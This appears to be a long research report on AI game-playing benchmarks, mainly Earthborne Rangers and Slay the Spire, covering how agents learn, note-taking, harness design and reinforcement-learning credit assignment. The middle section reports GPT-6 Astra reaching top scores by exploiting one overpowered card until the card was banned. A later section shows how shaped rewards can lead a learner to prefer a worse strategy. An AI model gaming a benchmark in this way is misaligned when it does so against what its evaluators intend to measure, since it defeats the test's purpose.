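The lost rounds limit how many objectives an agent can achieve. An expert achieves 20 objectives in about 75 rounds, or one in nearly four rounds. An agent that played as well as an expert for 39 rounds would therefore achieve only about ten. This is a rough estimate, since objectives don't come at an even rate, but it shows why better planning alone could not have raised the scores very far.

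An expert plays cards each round to neutralise threats efficiently, then pursues objectives. The agents often went straight for the objectives and took fatigue they could have avoided. Credit assignment could plausibly fail here, because progress towards an objective is visible at once, while the fatigue ends the day a few rounds early, hours of game time later. An agent that attributes the early end to bad luck or to its last few moves will repeat the mistake the next day.

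### Few decks, and a guide that helped a little

The choice of deck is the most important decision before a playthrough. Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) give 32 types of deck, but the models tried few of them. Each model used its most common type in between half and all of its learning playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried a fourth or a fifth as many decks as GPT-5.2 or the older Opus 4.1.

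Sticking with one deck can make sense, since eight practice games are too few to test 32 deck types and a player who changes decks every time learns little about any of them. But an agent that never changes its deck can't tell whether its low scores come from the cards or from how it plays them. With 24 practice games, an agent could play one deck repeatedly and still try others.

Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, and left all of them well short of 20. This suggests that finding a good strategy wasn't the agents' only trouble, since the guide should then have closed most of the gap. In OdysseyArena's lights puzzle, by contrast, stating the hidden rules raised strong models to 100%, because the rules were enough to compute the answer. In Earthborne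 Rangers, agents given advice about fatigue still have to use it to make a good decision in every round.

On 27 July Epoch replaced the guide with a fuller one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps towards a high score. The gain was larger than with the earlier guide, although Epoch gives no figure. This suggests that part of the difficulty in July was turning general advice into moves. But following a list of steps is weaker evidence of learning, and Epoch calls the new guide an "answer sheet".

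In a few informal experiments, Epoch also let the models run code or play through the coding programs Claude Code and Codex, but their play did not improve significantly. Code had helped GPT-5.5 a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, where the model could search an exact record of a game with fixed rules.

### The human players

Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, Epoch had people play under nearly the same conditions as the agents. It recruited 15 players from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for a score of 10 or more ("better than AI") and 50% for 15 or more. They used a text interface built on the agents' game engine. Like the agents, they had ten playthroughs with the last two scored, but they could stop early if they named their two scored games in advance. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

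Epoch excluded two people who dropped out, so the "median human" is the median of the remaining 13 players. The two who dropped out may have been the ones who were struggling. Some participants had played Earthborne Rangers before, and people who spend dozens of paid hours on a difficult board game are probably keener on such games than most. All of this makes the human baseline demanding for a model new to the game.

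### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

Scores jumped in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. The model scored perfectly in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile of one of the benchmark's makers. In Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) called this a creative way to break the benchmark.

The card lets a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The jump supports Epoch's July diagnosis, since the scores reached the maximum once a model found a way around fatigue. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had worked out how much it could do.

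On 22 September Epoch banned it, removing it from the game and from all the reference material. Epoch accepts that the strategy was legitimate, and its own best human player had used it too, but it argues that a benchmark of learning should not depend on whether a model finds "one weird trick". The ban makes sense for a test meant to measure improvement over many games, because a model that has the trick has little left to learn from further playthroughs. This holds even though finding such a trick is arguably what exploration is for, and Astra found one that every earlier model had missed.

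Epoch reran several strong models without the card and found no significant change in their scores, so the ban should not distort comparisons with older models. It does affect comparisons with people, because the human players could use the card and models tested since September could not. The best human score therefore comes from an easier version of the game.

Even so, Epoch reports that, since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best. Astra's score on the leaderboard comes from runs without the card.

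### Measuring learning separately from skill

A high score after ten playthroughs may mean that the model learned a lot or that it was good from the start. Since late July, Epoch has separated the two with a learning score. It runs the model again with only two playthroughs, tells it to score as high as it can immediately, and subtracts:

$$L = T_{10} - T_{2}$$

Here $T_{10}$ is the topline score after the full ten playthroughs and $T_{2}$ is the topline score of the short run. A model that scores 12 with practice and 9 without has a learning score of 3. Each topline score is the better of two game scores, so luck raises both about equally.

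*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a summary in An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement of a paper by Asawa and colleagues, describes a similar method for other kinds of work, including software engineering and signal processing. Each system does a sequence of tasks once with its history and once without, and the difference in performance counts as learning. Keeping the full history in context worked better than using products designed to serve as a model's memory. That isn't possible in EBR-bench, because ten playthroughs are far too long for any of the models' context windows.

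In July, the models' learning scores in Earthborne Rangers were indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, several frontier models gained 2 to 3 objectives when given ten playthroughs instead of two, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 in one experimental setting. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, a November model, as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain of 5 objectives, unless Ou counts only the standard setting.

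The smaller gains are uncertain. Epoch now runs each model five times per setting. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, the difference between two averages of five would have a standard error of about 1.9. A gain of 2 could then easily be chance, while a gain of 5 would be unlikely to be.

Comparisons with human learning are rougher still. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch subtracts the best score in a player's first two games from the best score in the last two. People knew that their first games would not count and may have used them to explore, which would make their improvement look larger than it was. Epoch read the records of their games and found no one who played as if the early ones didn't matter. Experienced players start with higher scores and have less room to improve. These biases would skew the measured improvement in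 opposite directions, so "almost as much as humans" is best read as a rough estimate.

A separate experiment from August 2026 compared how people and agents chose their moves. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, a Japanese digest of a paper by Guo and colleagues, reports that 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Over about ten matches, most students shifted from moves with the largest immediate gain to moves that brought gains later, and 29 of the 32 improved on a measure of behaviour specific to their game. Four AI agents designed to learn from their own play improved only briefly and intermittently. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents reflected on their games but failed to turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played. The Earthborne Rangers agents had much the same trouble in July, when they took notes for 30 playthroughs but kept running into the same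 fatigue.

### When to cut the history

Epoch also found that changing the compaction threshold could change a score by up to about three objectives. It tested five models at 250,000 tokens and again at about 90% of each model's context window, usually 880,000 tokens for OpenAI's models and 950,000 for the others.

| Model | Change in score at the lower threshold | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
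| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

Keeping more history helped only Fable 5, which suggests that forgetting alone doesn't explain why agents fail. GPT-5.5 did much better when the harness cut its history earlier, gaining about as much as models had gained from the first strategy guide. The other three changes are small enough to be noise.

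In *AgentOdyssey*, by contrast, seeing the full history doubled GPT-5's progress, but that history was much shorter. Several hundred thousand tokens of old card play may make the few facts that matter hard to find, and frequent compaction requires a model to extract them. Fable 5 may be better at finding what it needs in a long record. Epoch's results don't test either explanation, but they show that a single rule for managing memory can favour one company's models over another's.

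Epoch at first published each model's better result from the two thresholds. That tends to slightly overstate a model's performance, since the better of two noisy results is partly luck. To save money, Epoch now runs every model at 250,000 tokens except the Fable series, which it still runs at the higher threshold. The July report also used 250,000, so the flat scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were not caused by a threshold that hurt their performance.

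### The audit

Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review EBR-bench in July 2026. The auditors praised it as a test of game-playing, calling it "extremely well constructed", and found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed in August. They were more critical of it as a test of learning, because they thought the set-up might measure learning but drew out less than the models were capable of.

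They mainly argued that an agent can carry lessons from one playthrough to the next only through its notes and the compaction summaries, and suggested switching these off to see how much each contributed. Epoch agreed that lessons carry over this way but considered the experiment impractical, because models need compaction several times per playthrough. It offered the learning score as an approximation. The approximation works well when the score is positive, since the gain must have come through the notes, the summaries or both. A score of zero is ambiguous, because the agent may have recorded nothing useful or may have ignored good notes.

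The auditors also found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. As in Pokémon, bad notes may have done harm, which could help explain why some learning scores were negative. The auditors wanted the harness to make agents reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before compaction, and compact only at natural breaks in the game. Epoch declined all three because it wants to measure whether a model keeps good notes and copes with interruptions on its own. It found the argument for using one compaction method for all models compelling, but declined that too, because people will mostly use models with their developers' own methods.

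On the suggestion to allow many more playthroughs, Epoch tried runs of 18, found little effect and dropped them because of the cost.

The disagreement is mostly about what the benchmark is for. Epoch concedes that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that a model could learn, and says it prefers to measure how models perform "out of the box". A low learning score therefore applies to a model with simple software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, so giving models more help could plausibly raise learning scores on EBR-bench too.

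### Epoch's explanation

In July, Epoch concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", meaning the range of material and tasks they were trained on. The models had a clear score to aim for and many attempts, yet they barely improved with extra play in a game unlike what they had practised. Epoch thought that focused training would probably improve their play and that AI companies hadn't made it a priority.

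The July results fit that explanation, but poor notes or poor credit assignment would produce the same flat scores, and Epoch did not vary the training to separate these causes. Epoch attributes the later gains partly to better notes, a skill that applies to any long task and needn't come from practice on card games. However, *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that models also improved quickly in 2026 at Slay the Spire, a far better-known card game, and the companies have not disclosed how much their models practise on games of this kind. Testing Epoch's explanation directly would require an experiment like the one Lanxiang Hu's team ran on Sokoban, in which researchers train a model on similar games and compare its learning in Earthborne Rangers before and after.

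## Slay the Spire: how language models play a long game of chance

Epoch AI also tests models on Slay the Spire, a card game in which mistakes have harsher consequences than in Earthborne Rangers. An agent in Earthborne Rangers keeps the objectives it has achieved when its time runs out, but each attempt at Slay the Spire, or run, ends in a win or a death, and a player who dies starts again with nothing. Mega Crit released the original in 2019 and an early version of its sequel, Slay the Spire 2, in March 2026.

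### How a run works

The player begins with a small, weak deck and climbs through three acts, each a branching map that ends in a boss fight. In each turn of a fight, the player draws a hand of cards and spends limited energy on attacking and blocking, and then the enemies act. Each enemy shows what it will do next. After most fights, the player may add one of several offered cards to the deck or refuse them all. Health does not reset between fights, and at a rest site the player must choose between recovering some health and improving a card.

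A run that reaches the end covers about 50 floors. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) reports about 800 decisions in a run with one of the sequel's characters, about 85% of them inside fights. The rest are choices of cards, routes and purchases, which determine what the player can use in later fights. A card picked on the second floor affects every later fight, but at the end the player learns only whether the whole run succeeded.

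Chance makes that result hard to learn from. It determines which cards the game offers, the order in which the player draws them and which enemies appear, so a player can lose after good decisions and win after bad ones. If a card raised the chance of winning from 20% to 25%, a player would need about 1,100 runs with the card and as many without it to detect this reliably by counting wins. An agent that has played ten runs of Slay the Spire has learned almost nothing about a single card from its results, so it has to reason about why it won or lost.

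Players set the difficulty by choosing an Ascension level. Level 0 is the easiest, and each higher level adds a handicap while keeping those from the levels below. The levels go up to 20 in the original game and 10 in the sequel. The hardest standard test in the original is level 20 plus the Heart, an extra final boss. At level 10 in the sequel, the player has to beat two bosses in a row at the end.

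### The scores in October

Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark tests models on Slay the Spire and its sequel. Chen reports that frontier models could barely beat the original a few months before the launch. By October 2026, according to the summary in Chen and colleagues' AlphaDefect paper, the best models won up to 98% of runs at the original's level 0, but only up to 20% at its level 20 with the Heart and up to 35% at the sequel's level 10. Top human players reportedly win at least 80% at the hardest setting of either game. The models played through a computer-use harness, which lets a model operate a program much as a person would, so misreading the screen may account for some of the losses.

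These are the best scores of the best models, and luck inflates such figures. If a score of 20% came from 20 runs, its 95% confidence interval would be 8% to 42%. Small differences between models at this level mean little, but the gap between 20% and 80% is too large for luck to explain.

The hardest setting is also winnable. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a program trained only on this game that won 90 of 100 runs at level 20 with the Heart. A strong player can therefore win at least 90% of runs with that program's character, within the sampling error of 100 runs, so bad draws account for few of the language models' defeats.

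The gap looks smaller when measured per floor. If the danger were the same on each of 50 floors, a 98% win rate would mean a 0.04% chance of dying per floor, an 80% rate 0.45%, and a 20% rate 3.2%. A model that wins one run in five at the hardest setting therefore takes about seven times the risk per floor of a top player who wins 80% of runs, though it still survives nearly 97% of its floors.

Models did better in the sequel, which had been out for only seven months, than in the original, which people have discussed online for years. This is weak evidence that a lack of remembered guides was not what limited them at the hardest setting. The two games' hardest settings may not be equally hard, and the "at least 80%" figure for top human players is consistent with a large difference between the games.

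A claim that a model beats "the average player" depends heavily on which players are in the average. Mega Crit puts the human win rate at 16% on level 0, the sequel's easiest level. On level 10, the hardest, people win 11% to 20% of the runs uploaded to the website Spire Codex, depending on the character and the version of the game. The rates are similar because the players who upload level 10 runs are a much more practised group.

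### Playing too safely

In October 2026, Lowe and Keemink published SpireBench, which tests 20 language models on the complete original game at level 20. According to Chen and colleagues' AlphaDefect paper, Lowe and Keemink found that frontier models match the average human player but remain far behind experts. A Japanese news report from the same month, Fujiwara's *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (2026), appears to describe this study and lists GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 among the models. Its headline says that the models struggle badly in the second half of the game and die from playing too safely.

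The idea that caution can kill a player is familiar in this game. The choices that keep a player alive early often weaken the deck for the final bosses, which have so much health that the deck needs damage that keeps growing during a fight. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A player with 80 health has a deck that deals 12 damage a turn, and every enemy gets 5 damage a turn past the player's blocks. The game offers two cards. The first is a plain attack that adds 8 damage every turn. The second adds nothing on the first turn of a fight, 2 damage on the second, 4 on the third and so on. After $T$ turns the deck has dealt

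$$20T \quad \text{with the plain attack,} \qquad 12T + T(T-1) \quad \text{with the growing card.}$$

| Fight | Plain attack | Growing card |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enemy, 60 health | Won in 3 turns, 10 health lost | Won in 4 turns, 15 health lost |
| Final boss, 400 health | Player dies on turn 16, boss has 80 health left | Won in 16 turns, 75 health lost |

The plain attack is the safer choice in every fight before the last one, where it loses the run. The growing card makes the player lose 5 more health in each ordinary fight, and a player who can't recover that health along the way won't reach the boss in good shape. But an agent that judges cards by how much health they save in the next fight will always take the plain attack.

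This is also a hard case for credit assignment, because the mistake happened perhaps 40 floors before the defeat and looked like a success at the time. The record of the lost run shows a card that helped in many fights and a boss that was too strong.

Late deaths alone don't prove that caution caused them, however. Anyone who survives the early floors can only die on the later ones, and the final bosses are the hardest fights. Programs trained specifically for the sequel also lose there. Chen and colleagues cite one, playing at level 0, for which the last act's boss accounted for 7% of the decisions and 59% of the losses. Their own AlphaDefect wins well over half its runs at level 10, but its losses are still mostly to the final bosses. Showing that safe play is to blame would require changing the choices and checking whether the deaths then happen at different points in the game.

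### The sequel in its first weeks

For a short period after the sequel came out, no model could have read about its new cards and characters. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (ndwang, 2026) describes runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, which cost $100 in total. The harness gave the models the full state of the game as text, including every card's description and the enemies' intended actions. The models could also keep two sets of notes, one for the current run and one that carried over to later runs.

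The first character was the Necrobinder, who was new in the sequel and has a skeletal companion called Osty. Damage hits the player's block first, then Osty's health, then the player. Cards with the "summon" effect raise Osty's health, and one of the starting cards deals extra damage equal to that health. Summoning therefore strengthens both defence and attack, and the game displays a plain-English explanation of this on every turn. In four games, neither model worked this out or got past the first boss.

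Opus 4.6 did much better with the Ironclad, a character from the original game, clearing the first act and reaching the boss of the second. It also found some good plays, such as making an enemy take 50% more damage, drinking a strength potion, and then playing a card that hits twice.

This is what one would expect if the models relied heavily on remembered knowledge. The difference could also come from the characters' difficulty or from the models used, since Opus played all the Ironclad runs while Sonnet played some of the others. But people don't seem to find the Necrobinder harder. In uploaded runs from November 2026, at level 10 and on the same version of the game, players won 11.5% with her and 10.9% with the Ironclad. Those were practised players, so she may still be harder for a beginner. Memory likely had an effect, but there were too few games to tell much about its size.

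The Necrobinder games had no screen to read, so weak vision cannot explain the results. Hidden rules cannot fully explain them either, because the rules were in the prompt. But they were scattered over cards and status effects, and the player had to combine them into a plan, much as the Earthborne Rangers agents had to do with their strategy guide.

Opus 4.6 died to the second act's boss, a sandworm. The boss starts a timer at 4 that falls by 1 each turn, and puts six copies of a card called Frantic Escape into the player's deck. Playing a copy uses 1 energy and raises the timer by 1, so playing one each turn would have held the timer steady. The game only hints at what happens when the timer reaches zero. Opus reasoned that it didn't know, wrote "To be safe, I will not play Frantic Escape", and ended its turn to see what the timer would do. It died four turns later.

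In ARC-AGI-3, a player can undo a move or restart a level, so watching to see what happens is a reasonable way to explore. In a game where death is final, the agent also has to consider whether it would survive the result. Opus chose the action that looked passive and assumed it was therefore safe.

Both models also kept refusing new cards, on the grounds that a small deck is better. That is sound advice late in a run but usually fatal in the first act, when the starting cards are too weak to win with. The player in the worked example makes nearly the opposite mistake, taking whatever helps right now, but that too is a sensible rule followed at the wrong stage of the run.

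The models also had trouble with something much simpler. After declining the cards on offer, they returned to the reward screen, saw the card reward still listed, and opened it again, only to find the same three cards. This happened after every fight. The harness may not have shown them their previous step clearly enough, but a one-line note would have solved the problem, and neither model wrote one.

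The notes they did write were uneven. Opus recorded enemy attack patterns and damage figures that were worth rereading. Sonnet recorded that it had played a card on turn 3 and that this was a perfect decision. Sonnet's notes also mentioned items from its own runs, so Opus later believed it had those items. Neither model ever wrote down a question and a way to answer it, although both were confused about when one of the Necrobinder's main effects would kill an enemy. ndwang guesses that this habit came from training for coding, which rewards good summaries.

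In the same month that Opus 4.6 lost these runs of the sequel, METR (2026) had it recreate the original Slay the Spire as a text-only program, and the result was mostly playable but somewhat broken. Errors mattered less in this task than in playing the sequel, because a program with several faults can still be mostly playable, while one misjudged timer ended the run against the sandworm.

### A short prompt for every decision

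If a model's own notes can do harm, another option is to have the harness choose what the model sees. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built a system for the sequel that never adds past turns to the prompt. For each decision it writes a new, short prompt from five layers:

1. Fixed instructions about the agent's role.
2. A description of the current kind of decision, with the legal ways to answer.
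3. The rules for the relevant cards, enemies and items.
4. Summaries of similar situations in earlier runs.
5. Strategy guides, which the system calls skills and brings in when a certain situation arises.

The prompt therefore stays about the same size however long the run gets. During a fight, the system keeps a brief exchange about the current round and drops the earlier rounds. A typical run needed 67 calls to the main model. If every call added as much text as one of these prompts, an agent that reread its whole history each time would read about 34 times as much text as this system does. Developers can reduce the cost of this rereading by storing and reusing repeated text.

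Because the layers are separate, Cheng and colleagues could also switch one off and see what changed. They ran ten games per condition at level 0. The agent won 3 of 10 without the strategy guides or the summaries of earlier runs, and 6 of 10 with the guides. Adding the summaries made no difference, and guides that the system wrote by filling in templates did as well as guides written by people.

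The summaries may have added nothing because a player can see nearly everything that matters at each decision, including the deck, health, items and map. An agent therefore needs its history much less than in ARC-AGI-3, where it has to work out the rules from past moves. Cheng and colleagues also avoided looking up similar positions in old logs, because positions that look alike can require different plays.

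Ten games per condition is a very small sample. Cheng and colleagues report a 0.37 probability of a difference at least as large as 3 wins versus 6 if the guides had no effect. Each of the three conditions with guides had 6 wins in 10 games. Pooling them gives 18 wins in 30 games, and the same test gives a probability of about 0.15. Reliably detecting a real rise in win rate from 30% to 60% would take about 42 games per condition.

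The agent's 60% win rate is higher than Mega Crit's 16% for people, as is the lower end of the agent's 95% interval, 31%. But the people include beginners, and the agent had the rules and advice distilled from earlier play. A fairer comparison may be with other language models. Cheng and colleagues cite a public benchmark, AGI-Eval, in which five model configurations won no games at level 0. The benchmark also used a different harness from the agent's, so the comparison can't show how much the short prompts contributed. Nobody has yet run the same model in the same system with a growing history, which would be the direct test. When the team swapped in versions of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, the stored material helped some models more than others.

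The harness also reduced the number of decisions the main model had to make. Beyond the 67 main calls, a run involved roughly 500 smaller decisions, such as which enemy to hit, which the system settled with fixed rules or passed to a faster model. Facing 67 choices instead of about 570 gave the main model fewer chances to make a fatal mistake, so removing small decisions may matter as much as managing memory.

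In a second experiment, the summaries and guides could change between runs. The agent moved up a level after a win and tried again after a loss, and got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8. An agent can climb this way without winning most of its runs, since a player who wins one run in five passes a level in five tries on average.

The system compared the health lost in each fight with the usual loss against that enemy and drafted a guide when the result was bad. A draft became a new guide only if it helped in at least two of three trial reruns, harmed none, and differed enough from the existing guides. The system rejected most drafts or merged them with an older guide. It would have rejected Sonnet 4.6's note about its perfect decision on turn 3.

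### Fable 5's notes

Anthropic tested the simpler arrangement, in which the model writes notes to files and decides what to keep. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that this kind of memory improved Fable 5's play in Slay the Spire three times more than it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times more often.

Both figures are ratios, and Anthropic gave neither the difficulty level nor the number of runs. The first claim would be true if notes took Opus 4.8 one floor further on average and Fable 5 three floors further, or if they took them ten and thirty floors further. A run that reaches the final act can also still lose, and many end at the last bosses.

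Anthropic's comparison still adds to AgenticSTS, which mostly changed the stored material and kept the rest of the system the same. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same kind of storage and found that Fable 5, the stronger model, benefited more. Fable 5 may have written better notes, or it may have followed them better. Giving each model the other's notes would separate these two explanations.

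## Amber Eye: learning the same game from wins and losses

Amber Eye, which won 90 of 100 runs at the hardest setting of the original Slay the Spire, is a neural network that started with almost no knowledge of the game, not a language model. Its developer, 8e9f, trained it on one desktop computer for about a month, during which it played about 13.8 million games and learned from how they ended. Language models had read about the game before they played it, but Chen reported for Epoch AI that they win at most 20% of runs at that setting. Amber Eye's training is useful for studying credit assignment because nearly all its skill came from game results, which give very little information about any single decision.

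### How little one result reveals

Take a game of 500 decisions that contribute equally and independently to the result, with nothing else affecting it. Each decision explains one part in 500, or 0.2%, of the variance in results. For a player who wins half of all games, this is like a choice between one option that wins 52.2% of the time and another that wins 47.8%. To tell the two apart from their results, the player needs a difference of about two standard errors. With $K$ such decisions, that takes about

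$$N \approx \frac{2^2}{1/K} = 4K$$

games, or 2,000 when $K$ is 500. Even then the player would miss the difference about half the time. A test that finds it four times in five needs about 3,900 games.

A single batch of 2,000 games could test all 500 decisions at once if the same decisions came up in every game, but in Slay the Spire the cards, enemies and maps change from run to run. A neural network handles this by generalising, so what it learns about a card in one deck affects its choices in similar decks. It also needs new games as it improves, because a card's value depends on how well the player uses it. Amber Eye's 13.8 million games equal 6,900 batches of 2,000.

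Real games are noisy in the same way. Chen and colleagues, whose program AlphaDefect plays Slay the Spire 2, had 15 saved versions of one network play the same 1,000 seeds, each of which fixes the game's random choices. The versions won about equally often, but on 783 of the seeds some won and others lost. Their runs typically diverged in an early fight, where two actions looked almost equally good.

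### Turning results into better play

A policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of choosing action $a$ after observation $o$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The return is the sum of all rewards $r$ from decision $t$ to the end of the game:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

If the only reward is 1 for a win, then $G_t$ is 1 for every decision in a won game and 0 for every decision in a lost one. The policy-gradient method plays some games with the current policy, then changes the weights by

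$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t (G_t - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. The bracket sets how far to move in that direction or the opposite one, and $\alpha$ is a small step size.

The baseline $b$ is the return that the player usually gets. Without it, every action in a won game becomes more likely, blunders included, and a lost game changes nothing. With it, a player who wins 90% of games has a multiplier of +0.1 after a win and −0.9 after a loss. The average squared multiplier falls from 0.9 to 0.09, so the updates are much less noisy. The baseline does not change their average direction, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

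$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = 0$$

A fixed baseline still gives all 500 decisions the same multiplier, and only averaging over many games separates the good decisions from the bad. *sts-rl-agent*, a small public project, used REINFORCE, the basic form of the method, for choices outside fights in the original game and used a search program for the fights. Its win rate at the easiest setting rose from 6% to 14%, but the test used only 50 seeds, so the increase from about 3 wins to 7 could be due to chance.

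### What a value function adds

A value function, $V(o)$, estimates the return that the player can expect from a given point. If only wins earn reward, it is the estimated chance of winning. The learner can then judge a decision by how the estimate changes:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

If taking a card raises the estimated chance of winning from 40% to 46%, the decision gets a credit of 0.06, even if the player loses the game 40 floors later. Over a whole game, the credits add up to the final result minus the estimated chance of winning at the start, so the value function spreads that difference over hundreds of decisions.

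Some of each change is luck, because the next observation also includes the next draw of cards. Suppose half the variance at each of the 500 steps comes from the decision and half from luck. Each decision explains 0.1% of the variance in the final result, so detecting its effect from final results takes about 4,000 games. But it explains half the variance in its own $\delta_t$, so with a perfect value function about 8 games are enough.

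No learner starts with a perfect value function. The network has to learn $V$ from the same final results, and early in training many of its credits are wrong. Developers therefore usually blend the two kinds of evidence:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the decision gets credit only for the immediate change in the estimate. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals $G_t - V(o_t)$, the actual return minus the estimate. Values in between give some weight to the estimate and some to the result.

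### Search as a controlled experiment

Amber Eye learned with techniques modelled on AlphaZero, the program with which Google DeepMind mastered chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's method goes like this:

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each action and an estimate of the result.
2. A search program tries the promising actions in a simulator, follows each for some moves, and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches.
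3. The player takes an action that did well in the search.
4. Training moves the network's action probabilities towards the search's preferences, and its estimate towards the game's actual result.

The search makes credit assignment easier because it compares several actions from the same position. The actions share the same deck, player health and road ahead, so any difference in their results comes from the action or from luck, and the search can average out the luck by trying each action many times. Learning from finished games alone gives only one action and one result per position, and hundreds of other decisions affect that result.

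Amber Eye searches without knowing the game's random seed, so it cannot look up which cards come next. In the 100 test runs it examined about 262,000 positions per move, and a run took 30 to 60 minutes. Training runs must have used a far smaller search, because 13.8 million games in a month is about five games a second. The 90% win rate (95% interval 83% to 94%) is for the network combined with the long search used in testing, and the network alone would presumably win less often.

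### Rewarding progress

A beginner at the hardest setting loses every run. If only wins earn reward, every return is 0, so the baseline and the update are also 0, however many games the beginner plays. Developers get around this with reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress. 8e9f used it to train Amber Eye, and Chen and colleagues published AlphaDefect's rewards in full. In AlphaDefect, a run earns 0.02 per floor, up to 0.5 for the first act's boss depending on the character, 0.5 for the second act's boss, 1.5 for the first of the two final bosses and 4 for winning. A winning run earns about 7 in total.

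Shaped rewards can teach the wrong lesson. The table compares two invented decks under AlphaDefect's rewards, assuming a reward of 0.1 for beating the first boss. With the cautious deck, the player always reaches the last boss and beats it 40% of the time. With the ambitious deck, the player wins half of all runs and loses the other half to the second act's boss.

| | Cautious deck | Ambitious deck |
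|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 40% | 50% |
| Average reward if progress counts in every run | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Average reward if progress counts only in won runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |

With the usual rewards, the learner comes to prefer the deck that wins less. This resembles the overly safe play that may explain many of the language models' defeats. Late in training one character, the Defect, Chen and colleagues switched to the rule in the last row, which gives the progress rewards only after a win. The Defect became their strongest character, but it also had at least three times as much training as any other, so it is unclear whether the rule helped. The other characters kept the usual rewards.

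A reward for keeping health is riskier still. In the earlier example of a plain attack and a card whose damage grows, this reward would favour the plain attack in every fight before the one that matters. AlphaDefect gives no reward for health in full runs, only in separate practice fights.

### AlphaDefect

AlphaDefect has one network per character, and that network makes every decision in a run. The networks learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions each. At the sequel's hardest standard level, they win 62% to 77% of runs when they take the most probable action, and 68% to 80% when they use search in the hardest fights. These rates hold up in the released game, where the networks won 645 of 866 runs on a public livestream, against 642.5 expected.

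The system assigns credit on two timescales. Within fights, it uses the blended formula with $\lambda = 0.95$, so a later surprise counts 5% less for each decision in between. This suits card plays, whose effects appear quickly. It would work badly for choosing a new card, because only 8% of the weight would remain after a fight of 50 decisions. The system therefore treats each fight as a single step when it assigns credit to choices outside fights. All the reward from a fight goes to the last choice before it, and the weight falls by only 5% for each later choice outside fights.

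During training, the value function also receives information hidden from the player, such as the draw order and the coming enemies. The policy never receives this information. A bad draw lowers the estimated chance of winning before the cards are drawn, so the resulting loss counts less against the cards that the player chose to play.

These are sensible answers to the credit assignment problem, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the effect of either one separately. They began training a version without each, but stopped both early and did not report them. The tests they completed suggest that the network's inputs matter. When they continued one character's training without telling the network which card, relic or enemy was which, it won none of 1,000 runs. Without figures that the game engine computes, such as a card's damage after all modifiers, it won 49% of runs, compared with 57.3%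 for the full version. Removing the practice fights made no measurable difference that late in training.

A similar project shows how much such details can matter. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) also trained with PPO, using about 1.0 to 1.8 billion decisions per character. They restarted training from points the learner had already visited, most often where full runs were being lost. On an earlier version of the game, their networks won 80.2% of runs at the easiest level but only 8.05% at the hardest. Nobody has established why AlphaDefect does so much better at the hardest level.

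AI coding assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote almost all of AlphaDefect's software under the direction of its lead developer, Qiyue Chen. Language models were much better at helping to build a strong player than at playing the game themselves. In October 2026 the best of them won at most 35% of runs at this level.

### Why the same method costs language models more

Small networks take little compute to run. AlphaDefect's training collected 5,000 to 10,000 decisions a second while one graphics card did the learning. The blogger Pitkin recounts that David Rubinstein and others also used reinforcement learning to finish Pokémon Red with a network of fewer than 10 million parameters, although they gave it extra information about the game's state.

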